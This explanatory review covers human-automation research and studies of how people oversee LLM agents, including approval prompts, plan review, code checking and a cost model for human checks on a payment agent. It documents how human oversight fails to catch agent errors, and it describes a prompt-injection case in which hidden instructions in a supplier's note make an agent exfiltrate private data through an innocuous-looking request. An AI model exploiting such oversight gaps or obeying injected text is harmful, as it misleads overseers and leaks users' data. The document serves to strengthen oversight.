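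Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in more detail. The crew first spent about 30 minutes opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was expected to close a block valve to compensate. A second fault, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then activated the relief system. If the crew didn't close the block valve quickly, the plant could cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again. The failed valve and the second fault varied between the four conditions.

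Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that more automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the predicted effect, and the trend accounted for 30% of the variation in scores (p = 0.01). But the operators' own ratings matched the prediction, as they felt less in the loop when the procedures were more automated (effect size 0.20, compared with 0.30 for situation awareness).

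The same slides describe another experiment, on a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure. This experiment is closer to a direct test of the trade-off because it measured both sides. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

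### Whether the experiment tested the right failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve broke while the procedure system kept working. The procedure system helps crews manage faults, so automating more of it could plausibly improve their response to a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself would have had to stop working or give wrong instructions.

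This is the most serious objection, and an earlier publication lends it some support. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the crews' task performance as routine and left the return-to-manual column blank. In 2019, they treated it as failure performance. Both descriptions are defensible, because the aid was working but the plant had a fault. The result counts against the predicted loss only if it is treated as failure performance.

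Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the questionnaire developed from an eye-tracking measure, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 in absolute value with those from an established test. They chose a questionnaire because many standard tests interrupt the crews, which is a good reason. But the correlation was for the eye-tracking measure, so it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures the same thing as the established test.

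The objection about sample size has a better answer. Wickens and colleagues warned that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real loss of performance. In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusion after adding data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), although more data can't change which system failed.

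Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight, while Skraaning and Jamieson suggested the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. Both could be right. Skilled crews can also notice that they are less involved and work harder to compensate, which would leave their performance unchanged.

In 2024, Endsley, who had studied the loss of situation awareness under automation since the 1990s, also pointed out that every crew faced a stuck valve in all four conditions, so only the first could have been a surprise. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that crews continued to differ in whether and when they closed the block valve. These continued differences show that the crews had not all learned the solution. But people are usually worst at detecting the first failure, and each crew could face its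 first in only one of the four conditions.

Part of the dispute is about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal claim, which a sound experiment in a realistic setting can contradict. Endsley treats it as a claim that more automation makes serious failures more likely, not that it causes one in every study. Endsley's version fits the mixed results better but is harder to refute. It would be more useful to designers if it specified when to expect the performance loss.

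The nuclear experiment provides evidence that professionals can use more automated procedures without becoming worse at handling a fault elsewhere in the plant. It doesn't show how they would cope with a fault in the procedures.

### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a definition of automation failure limited to faults in the automation itself excludes some of the most dangerous cases, while one that covers every misunderstanding between a person and a machine is too vague to test. They proposed three types of failure caused by automation.

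In an elementary failure, part of the automation stops working, for example because it has lost power or has a programming error. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but act on bad data, operate in conditions its designers had not planned for, or conflict with another automatic system. In an interaction breakdown, the automation's design doesn't suit its users, for example because it hides the current mode or gives misleading support. A separate category covers human and organisational problems such as poor training.

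The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are an example of a systemic failure. The aircraft's MCAS software was meant to push the nose down near a stall, and it relied on a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor was wrong and the software responded as designed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024) that a person following the same signal would have seen the aircraft climbing and accelerating normally, and concluded that the sensor was faulty. They add that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it.

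Researchers rarely test people on failures like this. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving studies in which only two studies used a systemic failure. Many others had drivers take over from a car that could no longer drive itself, which is easier to stage and measure.

Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that a broken valve was a realistic failure to test in the nuclear experiment, but argued that their classification of failures mixed causes with effects. For example, a pilot might switch off an automatic system by accident because the controls were badly designed. Endsley also argued that the classification put too much blame on operators, and that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different types of failure.

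Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had set out to classify failures, not to model their causes, and that their list already attributed many human errors to problems such as poor usability and inadequate training. They accepted the third objection and said they had begun simulator experiments on systemic failures. That objection matters most for predicting human performance, because if people respond in the same way to a dead sensor and a misleading one, distinguishing between the two may help engineers with repairs but won't explain why people fail to recover.

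*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) suggests allowing several labels for one event. For example, if poor training left an operator unable to understand a confusing display, the record should include both the training and the display. A single label might direct attention to the operator and away from the organisation that chose the display.

### An agent that stops and an agent that carries on

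If the company's payment agent goes offline, the clerk knows at once that someone has to pay the invoices by hand, but may have forgotten how or may not know which ones the agent has already paid. If the agent pays £4,180 instead of £1,480 and reports success, the clerk has to discover the mistake before trying to fix it.

The chance of recovering from an error can be written as:

P(recovery) = P(noticing the error) × P(fixing it once noticed)

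In a total breakdown, people are almost certain to notice the failure, so return-to-manual performance mostly reflects their chance of fixing it. They may be much less likely to notice a plausible error. If a clerk noticed wrong payments as often as the aided spacecraft students rejected wrong diagnoses (57%), and could fix 90% of those noticed, the overall chance of recovery would be about 51%. Training the clerk to fix every noticed error would raise that chance only to 57%.

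The return-to-manual average of −0.34 is therefore a poor guide to how often people will catch an agent's mistakes. The situation awareness average of −0.29 is more relevant, because it includes some experiments in which people followed wrong advice or missed something the machine had failed to flag. But it also includes answers to questions about the state of the task, so it doesn't measure only how well people detect plausible errors.

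Skraaning and Jamieson's categories fit some agent failures better than others. If the mail tool drops the scanned correction and the agent acts sensibly on what remains, the failure is systemic. If the correction was in the prompt but the model misread it, the input was sound and no component stopped working. Language models occasionally make such mistakes in normal operation. An investigator could call the result misleading support, but that describes its effect on the clerk and doesn't explain the misreading.

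In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies lessons from aviation to AI agents and warns of automation that is "strong and wrong", meaning that it has the authority to act but can't detect when its model of the world is wrong. A re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents found that one automatic system could hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in a state from which the crew struggled to recover. An agent could similarly keep working around a broken tool, so that nobody learns of the fault until the workaround fails too. Something went wrong in all 18 aviation cases, so they can't show how often automation that masks a fault leads to trouble.

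The routine benefit is the best-supported part of the lumberjack effect, which gives companies a reason to measure routine performance and recovery from failure separately. A company that records only how fast the clerk and the agent process ordinary invoices will probably see an improvement as it automates more. To learn whether the clerk has become worse at catching wrong payments, or at paying suppliers when the agent is unavailable, it has to measure those as well.

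It is reasonable to test whether the boundary between analysis and decision matters for agents too, but the −0.90 does not estimate its effect on them. An agent may also have taken dozens of steps before a person gets involved. That person must then work out what the agent has changed and which of its conclusions are sound, and do the remaining work by hand, which is a much bigger job than the students in the spacecraft study faced.

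Ranking agents by degree of automation would be difficult too. Onnasch and colleagues could rank the conditions within each experiment because none of the experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one. Real systems are harder to rank. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to use records of how often and for how long each automatic device had been active to check how experts had classified the automation in six nuclear scenarios from a 1998 experiment. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. A company that ranked its agents by the number of tool calls they make without approval, or by the time they run unattended, could have the same problem.

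## How people oversee LLM agents

The experiments on complacency and automation bias mostly used machines that monitored gauges, tracked aircraft or steered a robotic arm. Someone overseeing an agent checks different things, such as a written plan, a proposed tool call or a finished report. A few studies since 2025 have looked at how well people check these, and Anthropic has published figures on how developers supervise its coding agent.

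### Editing the plan or approving each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separately varied people's involvement in an agent's planning and in its execution. The study recruited 347 people online to supervise the agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill, and analysed the results of 248 after exclusions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It wrote a plan and then turned each main step into a single tool call, in a simulation with no real money. About a quarter of the participants only watched, and another quarter could edit the plan. Of the rest, some could approve, correct or replace each tool call, and the others could do that as well as edit the plan.

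The agent's plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Results for three of the six tasks show how much depended on where people could step in:

| Task | Watched only | Approved actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor choice of itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarms (good plan, few errors) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

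The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could make only one call per step, so it dropped one of them. People who edited the plan could split the step. Those who only approved actions might notice the missing transaction but could not add it, and none of them got the right result.

For the trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, so editing it didn't help. The agent went wrong later, when it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving actions gave people a chance to correct that choice, but accuracy rose only from 6% to 23%.

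People's edits lowered the average quality of all three sound plans on a five-point scale, and in the alarm task this also made the outcome worse. Their edits improved the flawed plan for the currency exchange but made another flawed plan slightly worse. Across all six tasks, the four groups' accuracy ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not significant.

"Execution" in the study covers more than the action stage, so this is not strictly a comparison of decision and action. For example, the agent picked an itinerary while carrying out a plan, but picking an itinerary is a decision. The currency error was also partly a scaffold fault, since the same plan would have worked with software that could make two calls in one step.

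Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still gave the wrong result. The agent filled in a wrong value in 49% of these failures, didn't produce a valid tool call in another 49%, and chose the wrong tool in the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later tool call.

### Why involvement didn't improve trust

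He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give the right outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The groups that couldn't edit plans scored 50% and 51%, about what someone would have scored by trusting every plan, since half of the plans were fully correct.

The results for single tasks suggest that most people trusted plans whether or not they were flawed. In two groups, between 81% and 97% of people gave the calibrated answer when the plan was good, but only 3% to 21% did when it was flawed. People who edited plans also averaged 50% calibrated answers. Approving actions did not significantly change whether people trusted the right results after execution.

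He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. The flawed plans had the same numbered structure as the good ones and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Editing the plan also gave people little new evidence. They couldn't see how a step would become a tool call until the planning phase was over, when they could no longer change the plan. People who approved actions did see the calls, but an unsuitable itinerary looks much like a suitable one until someone compares it with the request, which here had 11 separate details. Taking part added to people's mental workload and made them less confident in general, without making them better at telling good work from bad.

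### Small errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants had the full set of controls. They could edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and look through a record of every step, with screenshots.

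Participants still accepted many wrong results. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza was wrong, as were five of ten attempts to list recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the twelve noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

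These errors came from different stages. In the recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll down to the recipes it needed, which is a perception failure. The estimated price could be an analysis or a decision failure, depending on whether the agent mistook its estimate for a fact. A plan to "find the ticket prices and compare them" would have looked fine in either case.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

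People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up the right kind of information, but the error may be in what it read there.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

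| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People accepted 11 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements were on good answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary record. The time saving is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

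The checklist itself may have raised confidence. The researchers put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

Showing people more of an agent's reasoning may not help them oversee it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could make users perform worse and left them poor judges of their own performance.

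### Where a check breaks down

Knowing that someone missed an error doesn't show what was wrong with their check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 36 people did while checking a coding agent's work on short Python tasks. Each person had six tasks: two where the agent's code was correct, two where it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two where it had a defect but passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

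This produced 71 usable cases of hidden defects, and people fixed 28 of them (39%). The other 43 checks broke down at different points:

| How far the check got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
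| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

One task was to total a customer's charges, some of which the company had refunded or cancelled. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

Most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking. In 29 of the 43 cases, they never tested a particular risk. This was easier for the students in the spacecraft experiments, who had learned which readings would confirm each diagnosis, than for the programmers, who had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. The five who had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognise it are more like the students who opened the right gauges without taking in what they showed.

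In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was a poor warning sign. Time spent was a better sign, as people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

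Skill at the underlying task seems to matter more than experience with agents. Self-described beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Mitchell and colleagues' argument that people need to keep their own skills to oversee an agent.

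Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An early failure had a longer effect in the spacecraft experiment, though the 11 cases here came from only six people. Overall, people did no better on hidden defects after an obvious failure than before one.

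Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to the defect. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

### How developers divide their attention

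Developers at work can choose when to check an agent, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. All had experience with coding agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers often began overseeing an agent before it had a task. Some wrote standing instructions about the project, which affect what the agent perceives, or listed things it must never delete, which restricts its actions. Others kept the default settings.

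Next, many developers planned the work with the agent. They questioned its proposed design, broke the job into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves. This kept them involved in the decision stage, and they did it partly to save themselves reviewing and repairing code later.

Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Stepping in could also fail to help. One developer found that an agent didn't recover after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

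Developers did most of their checking after the code was finished. They found this slow because they hadn't written the code, and each repair could change other parts that they then had to review again. The amount of code adds to the work. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' solutions on a standard programming benchmark are consistently longer than the reference solutions.

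To save time, developers relied on shortcuts, and the experiments give reasons to doubt each of them:

- Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. In the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of the runs with top-rated plans gave wrong results.
- Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. All the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the supplied tests. Wang and colleagues add that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence.
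- Some skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. The estimated aquarium price didn't look odd to half of the people who received one.
- Some trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. The least skilled programmers were also the worst at resolving hidden defects.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to examine everything an agent does. A quick look may be enough for a prototype that will be thrown away. The interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed by taking shortcuts, since they could describe only the errors they had noticed.

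### Approvals and interruptions in use

Usage logs cover far more people than interviews do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each request set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. A language model identified the decisions from transcripts, so the percentages are approximate. They also don't measure how carefully anyone checked the agent's decisions.

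Approval rates seem to reflect how closely people check an agent's work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic suggests that many people approve actions by reflex and examine plans more closely.

Approval rates alone don't prove whether people read actions properly before approving them. If nearly all the actions were harmless, a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject an error-free plan because they want a different design. To find out how often people approve actions without reading them properly, researchers have to include some actions that nobody should approve.

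In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed one permission request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. People may have become used to clicking "approve", but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

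The 13.6% catch rate may be too low for ordinary work, because the testers had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly, since it published the result while announcing an automatic check to replace these requests. But if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve about 59% of them.

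Many users stop approving individual actions. In figures Anthropic released in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. By about 750 sessions, that share rose to more than 40%, according to Blockchain News, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

The two trends are compatible, because someone who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions may partly replace rejections. The figures don't show whether interruptions caught errors, since people also interrupt because they want to add a detail or have changed their minds. They also don't show that experience made people more trusting, since those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

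Agents used outside programming also rely on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research by Pan and colleagues on 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Whether any study has isolated the stage

In the icing experiment, the status and command displays automated different stages of the same task, so the researchers could attribute differences between those groups to the stage. No comparable study of agents has come to light. The existing ones each leave something uncontrolled:

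| Study | Where people were involved | Stage of the agent's error | What prevents a comparison of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Planning, approving actions, both or neither | Mostly decision, with some scaffold faults | Different errors came with different tasks |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Throughout the run in one study, afterwards in two | Perception, analysis and decision | The researchers didn't control where errors arose |
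| Dissanayake and colleagues | Reviewing finished code | Unknown | The defects were in the code, with no earlier misreading or choice to trace |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Before, during and after the run | Various | Interviews don't measure how many errors people caught |
| Anthropic's experiment | Approving single actions | Unknown | Everyone did the same kind of check |

The study by He et al. came closest to isolating the effect of the stage where an error arises, because it varied people's involvement while keeping the tasks the same. To isolate that effect, an experiment would also have to vary the stage while keeping the task and the harm the same.

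The invoice case could serve as the task. In every version, the agent would try to pay £4,180 instead of £1,480. It might overlook the correction, read it but treat the original invoice as current, notice the conflict but decide to pay without asking, or settle on £1,480 but enter the wrong amount. Clerks would either choose which documents the agent reads, confirm what the company owes, decide whether to pay or ask, or approve the transfer, giving 16 combinations of agent error and clerk role.

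All the clerks would need equal access to the documents and equal power to correct mistakes. Otherwise, a difference between two groups might only reflect what they could see or change, as with the people who approved currency transactions but couldn't add the missing one. The experiment would also need invoices that the agent handles correctly, to measure how often clerks spoil correct work. The first error each clerk encounters should be counted separately, because noticing it may change how they check later invoices.

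Such an experiment would need about 1,500 people. Each of the 16 combinations would need about 95 to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that catches 40% of errors and one that catches 60%. A version with two kinds of error and two kinds of involvement would need about 380 people, which is more than He and colleagues recruited but far fewer than Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

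## Deciding where people should check an agent's work

The four-stage model began as a design tool, so its procedure is a natural starting point for deciding where to put human checks.

### Writing the agent's profile

A profile lists what the agent may read, conclude, choose and do without a person. After the overpayment, when the company began requiring approval, the payment agent's profile looked like this:

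| Stage | What the agent does alone | What the clerk still does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searches the mailbox and picks out the relevant documents | Nothing |
| Analysis | Works out what the company owes | Nothing |
| Decision | Chooses between proposing a payment and asking a question | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Action | Fills in the payment details and sends the money once the clerk agrees | Nothing |

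The first two rows show why the new approval rule is weak. The profile should describe what people actually do, so if the clerk is allowed to open the mailbox but never does, the perception row should still read "nothing".

A single autonomy level would hide this weakness. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* takes its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names them after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the agent's logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

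The scale does show where people lose influence over the plan. A consultant reviews the plan and can ask for changes, while an approver can see the plan but the agent doesn't ask for comments. The scale also covers whether the user can take over the work directly, which a stage profile could easily omit. Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as the developer's choice, so a very capable agent can have a low level. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues that instead links higher autonomy to progress in AI capabilities.

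But the scale doesn't distinguish an approver who sees every document from one who sees only the agent's selection. Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. If the user only has to give a simple approval, the second agent is not much safer.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. Testers would first run the agent without help, then gradually involve a user more until the agent passed enough tasks. This would measure how much help an agent needs from a willing tester, but not how much it would get from a clerk with 200 other invoices to process. Feng and colleagues leave open how to deal with approvers who agree to everything.

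### Following the 2000 model's design steps

For each stage, the designer picks a provisional level of automation and assesses how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. If the effects are bad, the designer changes the level and repeats the assessment. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and may change the level again. The procedure often leaves a range of acceptable levels.

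The order matters because an agent that is right 98% of the time can look safe to leave alone, even if working with it leaves the clerk unable to catch the other 2%. For the payment agent, the steps might lead to these choices:

- **Perception:** The agent sorts the mailbox, but the clerk can still see everything the supplier sent. If the mail tool can't read scans, the list marks them as unread.
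- **Analysis:** The agent calculates the amount due and shows which documents it used. The clerk works out some of the amounts independently to stay in practice.
- **Decision:** The agent handles small payments to familiar suppliers. When the amounts conflict or the bank details are new, it offers options and the clerk chooses.
- **Action:** The agent fills in the payment form, since retyping the details would add work and typing errors.

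"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) advises against a high level of decision automation for high-risk decisions, even if the earlier stages are highly automated. It makes an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. Shneiderman gives airbags and anti-lock brakes as examples of devices that have to act too fast for human control, whereas invoices can usually wait for a person to check them.

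If a designer automates a risky decision anyway, the model's creators recommended leaving part of the action to a person, who has a last chance to reconsider. This looks like a weak safeguard for agents, given how few of Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command. The evidence for treating decisions differently from analysis is also weaker than the 2014 meta-analysis suggested, so a company should test this advice on its own work before relying on it.

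### What each check can catch

People can check an agent's work at any stage, but each kind of check catches different errors and stops being useful for different reasons.

| Check | Errors it can catch | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|
| Showing sources | Perception: a document that the agent misread or left out, if the display includes it | People see that there are sources and don't open them |
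| Stating assumptions | Analysis: a false belief, such as "the original invoice is still valid" | The same assumptions appear every time and people skip them |
| Approving a plan | Decision: a missing step, a bad choice or a failure to ask | People approve any plan that looks reasonable |
| Approving an action | Action: a wrong amount or recipient in the tool call | People click "approve" out of habit |
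| Limiting permissions | Any stage, if the error leads to an action outside the limit | People grant every exception, or raise the limit to stop the requests |
| Making actions reversible | Any stage, if someone notices the error in time | People rely on being able to undo mistakes and stop looking for them |

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Showing sources could therefore make a clerk more confident but no more careful. Stating assumptions is also limited, because an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. An agent that missed the scanned correction wouldn't state that it was ignoring it.

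Permission limits depend less on anyone's attention. Shneiderman describes aircraft interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. A payment system could refuse to send money to a new account, or hold any amount outside a supplier's usual range. These rules would stop some errors whatever their cause, but the range rule wouldn't hold a payment of £4,180 if that amount is normal for this supplier.

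Reversing an action depends on good records as well as an undo button. Shneiderman notes that after trading algorithms caused sudden market crashes, managers could often repair the damage if they had adequate logs of the trades. A bank transfer is harder to reverse, so the company could hold each payment for a day before sending it. The delay would help only if something prompted someone to recheck the payment that day, such as a daily statement to the supplier.

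A more basic problem with approving single actions is that a harmful action can look harmless in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with another invoice task. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

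Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
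| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence linking the earlier steps to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The linking sentence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either prompt.

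The results probably overstate how well each of the four prompts works. Half of the requests were forbidden and each session lasted about 20 minutes, so people had good reason to stay alert. A clerk who sees one wrong payment in 50 would have much less reason to.

The linking sentence also needs a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues used separate software, rather than the agent's account, to record where the contents of each file came from. In tests without people, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. If a company can write a restriction precisely enough for software to enforce, it may not need to ask a person.

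### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 payments, gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs the company £500. For any check, the total cost is

total cost = N × c + N × p × (1 − d) × L

where N is the number of payments, c the cost of each check, p the error rate, d the share of errors that the check catches, and L the loss per error. All of the figures for this example are invented:

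| Check | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 20 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Plan review, catching 60% at £2 each | £2,000 | 8 | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Plan review after detection falls to 30% | £2,000 | 14 | £7,000 | £9,000 |
| Clicking to approve, catching 20% at £0.30 each | £300 | 16 | £8,000 | £8,300 |

Plan review is the best choice as long as people do it well. If they catch fewer than 37% of the errors, it costs more than clicking to approve, and below 20% it costs more than having no check. The company would still be paying £2 per review, so it might not notice from its accounts that reviewers were catching fewer errors until the losses arrived.

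The company could measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing some deliberately wrong payments into the queue, with the transfers disabled. If reviewers caught 30 out of 50, the 95% interval would be about 46% to 74%, all of it above 37%. If they caught 15, the interval would be about 17% to 43%, and the company couldn't be sure that plan review was still better than clicking. To slow the decline in detection, Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses to the interface.

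By the same formula, a payment is worth checking when c is less than p × d × L. If plan review catches 60% of errors, it is worth doing only when an error would cost more than about £167, so the company could exempt smaller payments. But expected cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. If one wrong payment could bankrupt the company, the company should block such payments or require a second person to approve them, even if the average loss is small.

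The formula leaves out wrongly rejected payments. With the most informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took 17 seconds longer per request than with the short description and rejected 5.8 percentage points more legitimate requests. If the clerk's time costs £20 an hour and each wrongly rejected payment costs £5 to sort out, the better prompt would add about £380 in costs per 1,000 payments. Each extra percentage point of detection saves £100, so the prompt would have to raise detection by about four points to pay for itself. The gain in the experiment was 31 points, so the prompt could still pay for itself if its effect at work were much smaller.

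### Using the stages of past failures

A check may be good at catching one kind of error and almost useless for another, and an overall detection rate doesn't show the difference. Suppose the company has labelled the 20 errors from its last 1,000 payments by the stage where they arose. In one version, 1 arose in perception, 3 in analysis, 13 in decision and 3 in action. In the other, the figures for perception and decision are swapped. The company is also considering a third check, which shows the clerk all of the supplier's documents next to the proposed amount.

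| Check | Perception errors caught | Analysis | Decision | Action | Cost each | Total, mostly decision errors | Total, mostly perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Plan review | 10% | 50% | 80% | 0% | £2.00 | £6,000 | £10,200 |
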